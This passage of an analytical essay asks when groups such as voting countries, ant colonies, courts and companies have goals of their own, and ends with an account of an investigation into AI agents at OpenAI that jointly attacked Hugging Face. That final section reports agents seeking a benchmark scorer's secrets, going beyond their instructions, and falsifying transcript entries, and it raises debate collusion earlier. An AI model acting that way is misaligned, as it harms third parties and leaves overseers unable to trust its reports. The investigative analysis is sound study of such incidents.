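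Jørgensen and colleagues use this to say when a group counts as one agent. The simple model replaces the members' separate decisions with a single group decision. The model must be a valid abstraction of the detailed game, and the group's decision must be the rational response to some utility function in every setting. They usually take "rational" to mean a best response, the choice with the highest expected utility given what everything else in the model does. The condition that excludes trivial agents still applies, so the group must behave differently in at least two settings.

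Members who share a goal can fail this test. Suppose two AI agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Each values the outcome at 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there indefinitely. A single agent with the same utility function would always choose the new format for both, so the simple model gives the wrong answer for this pair.

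The pair would pass if each agent assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then choose the new format. Whether members form a group agent thus depends on both what they want and how they reason about one another. A group stuck on the old format may look indifferent to an improvement that every member would welcome.

### The actor and the critic

The actor-critic system from machine learning shows that the opposite can also happen. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with a single decision, which two buttons and a lamp can illustrate. The left button turns the lamp on with probability 0.2 and the right button with probability 0.8. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off.

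The critic learns to predict a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the left button and 0.74 for the right, so the actor presses the right button. If an engineer then swaps the rewards so that an unlit lamp brings the higher reward, the critic revises its predictions to 0.74 for the left button and 0.26 for the right, and the actor switches to the left button.

Neither part would do this alone. If the engineer froze the critic's predictions before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep pressing the right-hand button. The critic would predict just as accurately if someone forced the actor to press the worse button. Together, though, they press whichever button is more likely to bring the reward, for every combination of probabilities. One can therefore remove the critic from the model and describe a single agent that maximises reward, which Jørgensen and colleagues prove is a valid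 abstraction.

The proof solves a puzzle from *Discovering Agents*. The usual analysis of incentives, applied to the detailed diagram, implies that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the lamp, although the pair clearly does. Kenton and colleagues suggested the single-agent diagram as an alternative but gave no argument for it.

The result assumes that the critic has finished learning. A half-trained critic makes wrong predictions and the actor follows them, so the pair may temporarily pursue something other than the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe agents that have settled into stable behaviour. The models do not capture how programs that learn from one another can cycle without settling.

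### When no group agent can appear

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. The conditions are that every member follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the model, that the simple model preserves every distinction in the information the group acts on, and that each intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. The members then respond to the same information in the same way in every environment, and so does the group in the simple model. The group therefore cannot adapt to a change in what its actions achieve.

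The condition about information is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, suppose three programs choose the first site when a light is red and the second when it is amber or green. An observer who cannot tell red from amber records both as "warm". While red is common, the programs appear to choose the first site when the light is warm. If amber becomes common instead, they appear to have switched to the second site, although their rules are the same.

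Jørgensen and colleagues hope results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, and a proof that they cannot form a group agent would rule out one form of collusion. But the proposition covers only members that follow fixed rules, which presumably excludes debaters that adapt to their opponents. Jørgensen and colleagues call the proposition a first example and say a fuller theory is still needed.

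### Five countries and a thousand voters

To measure how nearly a group behaves like one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is:

a × own country's pollution − b × (own country's pollution)² − d × (world pollution)²

The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes further pollution at home less and less attractive, and the third is the harm from all five countries' combined pollution. Each citizen has slightly different values of a, b and d. The experimenters intervene by lowering a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and then calculate the outcome from which no citizen would want to deviate.

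The simple model has five countries instead of 1,000 citizens. Each country has a utility function of the same shape, with its own values A, B and D, and in equilibrium it chooses:

country's pollution = A ÷ 2B − (D ÷ B) × world pollution

To find out how strongly a country reacts to the others, Jørgensen and colleagues changed only foreigners' preferences and recorded what the country did. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict A ÷ B for each country from the changes in citizens' preferences. They tested the predictions on 500 new sets and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the original level of pollution.

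| Voting mechanism | How a country sets its pollution | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
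| Random dictator | A citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The errors are averages over the 500 tests, added up across the five countries.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the country is an agent by construction. The citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same shape, in which A is the sum of all the a's, and likewise for B and D. The country maximises this sum exactly, and the small remaining error comes from the estimation. No citizen has to care about the total, so this is a clear example of a group having a goal that none of its members has.

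Median voting offers no such guarantee. It probably comes close because the citizens have similar preferences, so when the median voter changes, the new one wants nearly the same thing. In a country split into two hostile camps, a small shift in numbers could move the median a long way, and one utility function might predict the result badly.

Under a random dictator, the country's utility function changes each time someone draws a name. Each decision is rational for the dictator who makes it, but no fixed goal explains the whole series. Jørgensen and colleagues gave the model the citizens' average reaction to world pollution instead of estimating one, and it still did worse than the baseline. Part of the failure may be due to the method. The interventions move pollution by only about 1.25 in total under the other two mechanisms, while variation between dictators causes errors of more than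 4, so the network may have learned random patterns in who was drawn. A model that predicted a range of outcomes instead of a single level might have done better.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism. They gave the citizens utility functions of a convenient shape, assumed the same shape for the countries, and let everyone reach equilibrium. Real voters don't work out the best response to five countries' pollution, and real governments contain parties, ministries and lobbyists.

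The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores every intervention, so beating it does not show that the countries' supposed goals made the prediction accurate. A neural network trained to predict pollution levels directly from citizens' preferences, without reference to goals, might have done just as well. Comparing against such a network would have been fairer, for the same reason that Orseau compared agents with devices.

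### Ant colonies choosing a nest

Experiments on ants avoid the worry that someone built the goal into the model. When a *Temnothorax* colony's nest is damaged, scouts look for a new site and recruit nestmates to it, and eventually the whole colony moves.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, found that ant colonies avoid an error that lone ants make. The error is the decoy effect, in which an inferior extra option changes the preference between two better ones. Animals that weigh options against each other are prone to it. For example, an animal might have to choose between a dark nest with a wide entrance and a brighter nest with a narrower, safer entrance. Adding a third nest that is as bright as the second but has a wider entrance makes the second look better by comparison, and the animal may switch to it although neither original nest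 has changed.

No single utility function over the nests can explain a preference that reverses in this way. If the individual ants' preferences reverse but the colony's does not, the colony is therefore a better candidate for having one goal than the ants in it. This is contrary to the intuition that groups are less consistent than their members.

The mechanism seems to be that the colony spreads the work out. Sasaki and Pratt explain that its decision emerges from local interactions among many ants. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) used models to show that the ants need not compare nests. Each scout recruits nestmates if the nest it has found meets its own standard, and keeps searching if not. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* connects the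 two findings, since an animal that never compares options avoids the errors that comparing causes.

Timing supports the same conclusion. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, a lone ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, as one would expect if it were comparing them, whereas a colony takes less time when the nests are similar. Colonies did worse than individuals at an easy perceptual task, though they did better at a difficult one.

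The threshold rule is an alternative to the idea that the colony represents the best nest as its goal. It doesn't refute the claim that getting a good nest is the goal, since it explains how the colony gets one. The decoy experiment also leaves that claim open, because it adds an option without changing what any choice leads to. It tests whether the colony's choices are consistent, not whether the colony would adapt, so a colony with a fixed preference for dark nests would pass. The kind of test Kenton proposed would require making dark nests bad for the colony, perhaps by letting them flood, and seeing whether it learned to choose bright ones.

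The consistency is not universal either. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* says only that these ants are immune "in some situations". It also notes that slime moulds, which likewise decide without a central controller, change their preferences when an option is added.

### Ants and people moving a load

Longhorn crazy ants together carry food far too big for any one of them. When their load hits an obstacle, the group stops heading straight for the nest and swings from side to side along the barrier, which helps it get round. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that neither any individual ant nor the averaged efforts of ants that all know the way home can account for the swinging. The study traces the switch to conflicting forces on the load, although changing methods when one fails is also what one would expect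 of a group with a goal.

The same ants took part in the most direct comparison of groups and individuals so far. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. The task was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, and the obvious moves led to dead ends. The ants, which mistook the load for food, worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80 (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. Humans*, 2024). The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Some groups of people wore masks and sunglasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling, much as the ants did.

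Giancotti reports in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* that very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups did so about half the time, and large groups always did, given enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in under 13 attempts. Silent groups of people managed this only about 17 per cent of the time and talking groups about 75 per cent. People outperformed ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones, despite the Weizmann Institute's headline that cooperation worked better for ants.

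Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a short-term memory that exists only in the group. In their model, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then pulls in the direction the load is already moving. When many ants do this, one newcomer can't reverse the motion, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. People in silent groups went along with what they thought the others would choose, and so kept trying the obvious moves first.

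The experiment provides good evidence that a group can have an ability its members lack, but much weaker evidence that it can have a goal its members lack. Each new ant already pulls towards the nest, and each person had agreed to get the load through the maze, so the members shared the group's goal. The silent groups did worse than single people although everyone wanted the same result, which shows that sharing a goal does not necessarily make a group better at achieving it.

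The ants raise a difficulty for the formal definitions as well. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants follow the same individual rules whatever the shape of the obstacle. If so, and if the description includes everything the ants can sense, the proposition about fixed rules implies that the carrying group is not a non-trivial agent, because it has one rule that produces different movements in different mazes. But if we describe the whole journey as a single choice of route, the group chooses a new route when the maze changes. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so this seems to illustrate MacDermott's complaint that nobody has defined what a mechanism is.

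The word "agent" can also mislead here. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes a group of ants carrying a load as a "single effective agent", but in the physics sense of a particle that moves under its own power. Physicists can model many ants as one such particle and predict their motion without attributing a goal to the ants or the particle.

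### Clearing a path for a load that isn't there

Another study of longhorn crazy ants comes closer to isolating a goal that no member has. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, noticed that while some ants haul a large load, others remove gravel from the path between it and the nest before the load arrives. This saves a lot of time, because a large load took a median of 13 seconds to get through an empty corridor and 182 seconds when the ants first had to clear it of beads. Ants carrying crumbs took one second in the empty corridor and two seconds in the one with beads.

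The ants removed 259 beads in four experiments with a large load, when clearing was useful, but only 12 in six experiments with a pile of crumbs. One would expect this pattern if the group cleared the path in order to get the load home.

To find out what makes ants clear beads, Fonio and colleagues first checked whether the ants respond to crowding. Ants that removed a bead had met about as many nestmates in the previous ten seconds as ants that left one alone. Next, one researcher picked 155 encounters between an ant and a bead, and another, who didn't know how the encounters had ended, looked for fresh scent marks nearby. The marks turned out to be the trigger. Ants cleared beads near the marks even when they had never come across the load or when the trial had no load.

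Fonio and colleagues conclude that individual ants have no internal representation of what the clearing is for, and that the goal-directedness emerges in the group. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is harder to assess, because the ants cleared a path even when there was no load, which looks like a fixed response to a scent. But a person who is wrongly told that a piano is coming will also clear the hallway, and we wouldn't infer that the person has no goal. The colony passes on information about a load through scent marks, so in the trials without a load, it may have had a goal but been misinformed.

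An experimenter could separate these readings by continuing to supply scent marks without a load for weeks. If the colony gradually stopped clearing beads, it would be adapting to what its actions achieve. If it kept clearing them as much as before, the adaptation more plausibly happened through natural selection, which shaped the ants' response to scent, much as a thermostat is useful because of how people designed it.

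## Reading a group's intention from its decision procedures

Courts, committees and companies usually keep minutes. An investigator who can read them has to infer much less from the group's behaviour, but needs to know the rule the group uses to turn its members' opinions into a decision, because the same opinions can lead to opposite decisions under different rules.

### Three judges and a builder

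Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. He owes them if he had a valid contract (p) and failed to do what it required (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Failed to do the work (q) | Owes damages (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on the conclusion, the builder pays nothing. If it votes on the premises and then draws the conclusion, he has to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. This is called the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma.

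With a third requirement, that the customer sued in time, the court can even rule against the opinion of all three judges. If each judge rejects a different requirement, each requirement still passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the requirements separately orders the builder to pay.

Polling these judges about damages would suggest that the court sides with the builder, while polling them about the premises would suggest the opposite. Both polls could be accurate about the judges and still omit the court's rule for reaching a decision.

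The hospital committee could get into the same position over several months. In January it votes that waiting times are longest near the river, in February it votes that it can afford a clinic there, and in March it treats the riverside site as settled, although most members doubt at least one of those two claims. A vote is evidence of a group's intention only if it goes on to guide the group's planning. The committee's votes would be a better guide to what it does than a poll of its members if it then hires surveyors, but a worse one if it quietly drops the plan.

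### Why no better voting rule removes the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the paradox is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that has to judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all of these. No rule for combining the members' judgments can meet all of the following conditions:

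- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its judgments.

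The example of the three judges shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. "The contract was valid", "he failed to do the work" and "he owes no damages" have two supporters each, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the court must accept that there was no valid contract, that he did the work, and that he owes damages, which is also a contradiction. The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tied vote on a single proposition causes the same problem.

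Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that the theorem borrows its method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, although that theory could not explain the dilemma in its usual terms of preferences.

Real groups function by giving up one of the conditions, and it helps an investigator to know which. A court that votes on premises gives up systematicity, so someone has to decide what counts as a premise, and a clever chair may use that decision to control the result. A firm whose founder decides everything gives up anonymity, so it makes sense to ask the founder what the firm intends. A jury that needs unanimity gives up the guarantee of reaching a verdict.

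*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) showed that majority voting gives consistent answers if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The three judges can't be ordered this way. B and C are each alone on one premise, so each has to be at an end, which leaves A in the middle with opponents of damages on both sides. If a group's members can be ordered in such a line and the group decides by majority, polling them on each proposition gives the group's answers, but one has to check both conditions first.

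### Peter French and the company's reasons

The theorem doesn't determine which decisions belong to the group. A company's employees do thousands of things a day, and most people would attribute only some of them to the company.

French looks for a company's intention in its decision structure. The organisational chart shows who holds which position and what powers go with it. The recognition rules show when something counts as the company's decision. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement for a board vote, and others come from the company's policies. French thinks that when people act in their positions, follow the procedure and carry out a policy, we can truly describe the same events both as people acting for their own reasons and as the company acting for its reasons. Suppose one director votes for a new mine because she wants a promotion, and another because he wants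 to go home. The company decides to open the mine because its policy is to expand in copper, and we can know this without knowing the directors' reasons.

On this account, if the chair of the hospital committee signs a lease for the riverside site before any vote, she is acting on her own. If the committee votes for the site and the treasurer signs the lease while hoping the project fails, the committee still intends to build there.

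Critics objected that if a company's charter defines which acts belong to it, a company could never act illegally, since no charter authorises crime. The natural reply is to count the policies a company follows as well as those it has written down. That seems right, but it makes the investigator's job harder because some of those policies are undocumented, a problem courts have long struggled with.

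### How courts find a company's state of mind

Many laws apply only to someone who knew or intended something, so a court has to decide what that means for a company. There are three main methods.

The traditional way to identify a company's intention is to find a person who held it. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, the usual view is that a company can think and act only through human beings, so its state of mind has to be theirs. The obvious candidates are the board, or someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". This works well for a family business, but in a large company the senior people may know little about daily operations, and some may prefer not to know.

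Another method is to add up what the employees know. The standard example is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, an American federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to one branch, handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time. The jury convicted the bank, while McDonough and two head tellers went free.

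The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and that a company can't plead innocence on the ground that nobody combined it.

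That may be a fair rule for assigning blame, but it may not reliably predict what a group will do, because what one member knows may never reach the others, as with the three backup agents.

Employees' intentions are even harder to combine, and the court didn't try to do so. To find the failure to file wilful, the jury had to decide either that an employee had deliberately not filed or that the bank itself had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". The jurors were to judge that indifference by how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings.

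The newest method is to infer a company's intention from how it operates. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, calls her version "systems intentionality". Companies have no natural minds, so they need systems, policies and practices to do anything on purpose, and she argues that these both reveal and constitute their states of mind.

Bant usually illustrates this with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, and we can know this without reading the cook's mind. This holds even if the helper who beats the eggs is daydreaming, or wrongly believes that beating them will ruin the cake. But suppose the cook claims to be following a cake recipe and repeatedly produces pancakes without changing anything. Bant would conclude that the cook means to make pancakes, unless the cook can prove it was a mistake, caused for example by a broken food processor.

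A company that runs a system intends to run it, which she thinks follows from its being a system. Whether the company also intends a particular result depends, in her view, on how the system works. The evidence might include sales scripts, bonus rules, software defaults, and what the company did about complaints.

### What the High Court of Australia decided

The model's first major test was *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), in the High Court of Australia. Captain Cook College sold online courses to students whose fees the government paid as loans. Recruiters earned commission for signing people up, and the College knew that some of them used unfair tactics. It had two safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they had enrolled. One was to withdraw students who never took part online and didn't answer calls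 or emails. With the safeguards in place, about half the students withdrew before the date on which the College could claim their fees. In September 2015 the College removed both safeguards, and its income rose sharply.

The law forbade unconscionable conduct, and the College argued unsuccessfully that it could not have broken it unless it had intended the risks to materialise. Justice Gordon relied on Bant's work and wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". She found that the new system pursued profit at the students' expense, and that the College knew this. Justice Edelman accepted that the College might not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake, but found that it had chosen to enrol them as a means to profit.

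Edelman's point answers a question raised by the ants, which need leaves to feed their fungus and strip the tree as a by-product. The unsuitable students seem more like the leaves than the bare tree. Each of them brought in a fee, so much of the extra income presumably came from enrolments that the safeguards used to stop. A college could be profitable without harming students, but this plan for making money depended on enrolling the unsuitable ones.

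Only two of the High Court's seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, set out at length an approach in which corporations think and act directly through their systems. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article from the University of Melbourne, overstated the decision by reporting this as the court's finding. Bant says it is "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's reasoning, and Cheong, another legal scholar, also counts them as supporters. That would make four judges, but they would be supporting two different versions of the approach. Edelman's refers to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon's includes practices that develop on their own.

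Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot took a more conventional route. In the extracts from their judgment in *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), they reply that the College's argument left out important facts. The College had made the changes to stop losing market share, knowing that more unsuitable students would probably be enrolled.

The older method also survived. Blake Wills, who ran the College for part of the period, was liable because he knew the essential facts, whether or not he thought the conduct was unconscionable. The parent company was also liable through him.

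Later rulings have not settled how far the systems approach reaches. When the College case returned to the trial judge in May 2025, the judge mainly had to decide on penalties and a possible disqualification, according to Sprintlaw. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Beacon Products Pty Limited* (2026), Justice Halley had to judge sales systems under the same law, including a practice of confirming orders that customers had never placed. The same court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Noumi Limited (No 7)* (2026) cites the College case, along with an older authority on people who take part in someone else's breach. A judge can condemn a sales system or cite the College case without accepting any theory of corporate minds, so neither ruling is good evidence that Bant's model has become settled law.

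### One bank, three methods

The Bank of New England shows how much depends on the method.

| Method | Relevant evidence | What it suggests about the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Find a senior person | The evidence concerned tellers, branch staff, an auditor and a project coordinator, with nothing about the board. | The bank had no intention to break the rule. |
| Add up employees' knowledge | The coordinator had told branches in May 1983 to report multiple transactions that came to more than $10,000 in a day. Tellers knew what McDonough withdrew, and staff suspected that he was a bookmaker. | The bank knew that it had to report the withdrawals. Why it didn't is left open. |
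| Read the system | The branch manual called for reports, but the branch filed none for this customer on 31 occasions. | The bank's practice was to leave him alone, unless it can show a mistake. |

American law is less strict than the first row, because it counts the state of mind of any employee doing her job as the bank's own. One teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". If this is true, then by this standard the bank intended not to file on one of the 31 occasions.

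The most telling evidence is how the bank responded after investigators told the branch manager and a head teller, on 7 August 1984, that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the last one, from 31 July, but it filed nothing until May 1985, after it had received a subpoena. The test is similar to the experiments with mice and cheese. The bank didn't change its behaviour when it was given the information it might have lacked, which counts against an innocent mistake. This isn't conclusive, since a bank under investigation may have other reasons to do nothing.

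Inferring the bank's intention from its procedures also requires deciding whether to look at one branch or the whole bank. If the bank's other branches reported similar customers, then the bank had a working system and one branch broke it to please a customer. If no branch ever reported such withdrawals, the manual was for show. We can't tell which is true from McDonough's withdrawals alone, because they all took place at one branch.

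### Neglect, and policies that nobody follows

A system can survive simply because nobody looks at it, so an office that loses letters for twenty years may have no purpose in losing them. Gordon's claim that "[s]ystems are inherently purposive" is open to this objection, as is Stafford Beer's similar-sounding claim that the purpose of a system is what it does.

One of Bant's two replies is that a company's systems rarely run smoothly by accident, so the company should have to prove its mistake. Placing the burden of proof on the company is a sensible way for a court to decide a case when the evidence is inconclusive, but it adds nothing to the evidence. An investigator who only wants to know what the company was aiming at has no reason to presume the answer.

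Her other reply, which draws on French's later work, is stronger. How a company reacts to the harm it causes is part of its system, so a failure to correct a problem is some evidence of what it wants. By itself, this still can't separate intention from laziness. It helps to check whether the company was lazy about everything. The Australian Institute of Professional Education, another college that Bant discusses, counted how many students each of its recruiters signed up and dismissed those who brought in too few, so it was not neglecting recruitment. Yet it did not supervise how they recruited, and many complaints led to no significant changes. Enrolments rose sharply while the number of staff to serve the students stayed the same.

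The case of a third college, Empower, is less clear. Nobody alleged that any officer knew of any specific misconduct, and the college had no scripts instructing recruiters to mislead people. The judge still found the enrolment system unconscionable and spoke of "callous indifference". That seems a better description than intention, because it implies only that protecting students was not among the college's goals, not that the college aimed to harm them.

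Stated policy can also differ from practice, as it did at the bank. This is a problem for French if an investigator takes a company's policies from its handbook. Bant avoids this by looking at the system the company actually runs. For instance, a contract clause saying that recruiters are not the college's agents doesn't settle whether they are. She also worries that Edelman's version, with its emphasis on senior people's authority, would let a company deny responsibility for a long-standing practice because its executives had failed to notice it.

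But practices can belong to the employees rather than to the company. The recruiters who misled students wanted their commissions, so one could argue that the misconduct shows only their own goals. The judge in the Institute's case reasoned that even if some recruiters' acts were not legally the Institute's own, the misconduct was still relevant to what kind of system it ran, because the Institute had written the contracts, set the large commissions and omitted the checks. In other cases, one can tell the two apart by looking at what happens when a manager finds out. A company probably means a rule if it disciplines people for breaking it, but not if it promotes them.

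### Groups with no procedure to read

Looking at decision procedures doesn't help much with a crowd, which French distinguishes from a corporation. People running for shelter have no positions, votes or policy. The same is true of the ants, and of the fish market as long as the sellers set their prices separately. If some sellers meet every week to agree on the price of cod, they have a procedure of sorts, but they probably keep no minutes, so an investigator would have to reconstruct it from what they say.

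Bant applies her model to networks of separate companies when one company has enough control over the part the others play, as the colleges had over their recruiters. The result is the controlling company's intention, which may not be what someone asking about the whole network wanted to know.

Some groups of AI agents have a lead agent or a rule for settling disagreements, and we can interpret these much as we would a committee's rules, once we have checked that the agents follow them. But usually someone outside the group wrote the rules. Bant treats the defaults and settings of automated tools as evidence of what the company that deploys them wants, so by her method a group of agents working for a company would be evidence of the company's intentions before it was evidence of any intentions of its own. Where the agents have no fixed procedure, the messages they sent each other may be the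 best record of how they reached a decision.

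## Reading purpose from messages between AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given the agents a charter or a voting rule, so an investigator has to infer their goals from what they did and wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to do this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

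The investigators could read the agents' messages, much as a court investigating a company can read its memos. They could also read the reasoning that the agents wrote down before acting, which gave them an advantage over such a court.

### What the investigators could read

OpenAI gave them the contents of the agents' main message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's run that includes its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long.

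A program sorted the messages by form, mostly by how they began. For the week of the attack, it counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions and requests, 6,700 results and 3,800 that coordinated work, for instance by claiming a task. These counts are a poor guide to purpose, because the program would classify an order phrased as a reply as information-sharing. To find out what the messages were for, the investigators had AI models read them in context and sort them by project. The models could not reliably tell two of the main projects apart, so the investigators merged those two categories.

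The investigators also traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. As a test, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, so the transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts was much less complete, and the investigators could find authors in it for only three of 15 messages about the attack.

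Tracing also corrected a mistake about leadership. The investigators at first thought a name that recurred in the messages referred to a phase of some joint project. The fuller set of transcripts showed that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. Someone with only the messages could have missed one of the group's leaders.

The investigators spent six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that its summaries may present the agents' reasons too charitably and overstate their teamwork, which would make a group goal seem more plausible. They did not catch the model lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, a column about the investigation,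 argues that the hope of countering rogue AI with other AI "came up short". The investigators reply, in effect, that people could not have read so much in the time available.

Most of the transcripts are missing a little of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contain entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they concerned what an agent had done rather than what it had thought, so they probably do little to weaken conclusions about motive. OpenAI also allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest.

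### The scorer or the answers

The obvious guess is that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be solved in the permitted way, so an agent given one of these had a reason to look for the answer elsewhere.

Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a theoretical analysis of the incident, points out that every agent on the board could get a correct answer without effort from then on. If the agents had wanted only answers, they could have stopped about two days before the main attack.

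The agents continued because they thought a correct answer would not be enough. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how an agent reached its answer, and would fail any agent that used an unapproved method. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

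Without the written records that revealed this false belief, the agents' behaviour would have been very misleading. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked would have seen them pass up a perfect score for days, and might have decided that they did not care about passing.

The investigators measured how common each motive was among the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI model tagged every motive each agent had expressed.

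| Motive the model detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the software in a task reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

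These figures don't separate the motives well. The average agent received between three and four tags, and at least 86 agents must have received both of the top two. When the model had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Even this division is unclear, since an agent might want records of other runs because they show how the scorer works. The investigators had no time to check the tags, and agents that joined at other hours may have had different reasons. The fact that the agents already had the answers supports the investigators' conclusion better than the tags do.

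OpenAI describes the motive differently in its technical report on the incident. It calls the attack a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks, and says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in both the agents' goal could be to pass the test, whether by finding solutions or by learning about the scorer. OpenAI's account fits the first evening, when agents were asking each other for test material hosted on Hugging Face, better than it fits the height of the attack.

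### One shared goal or a thousand similar ones

Wijk and colleagues write that the agents with impossible tasks had "a common objective" of finding a general way to get a passing score. Like the sentence about the leaves and the drain, this is ambiguous. Perhaps each agent wanted to pass, and a general method happened to suit them all. Or perhaps the agents were jointly directed towards finding the method and would have made up for one another's failures. A few coordinators may also have had the aim while the others followed instructions. Another rival explanation, that the goal was a designer's, is easy to set aside because the instructions permitted only the intended solution and the agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond them.

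The idea that the agents had many similar goals is plausible from the outset, because about 95 per cent of them ran on the same unreleased research model and all were taking the same test. Like the two hunters who had never met, they could be expected to go after the same thing. Self-interest also explains much of the cooperation, because a method that worked for any task would work for an agent's own task.

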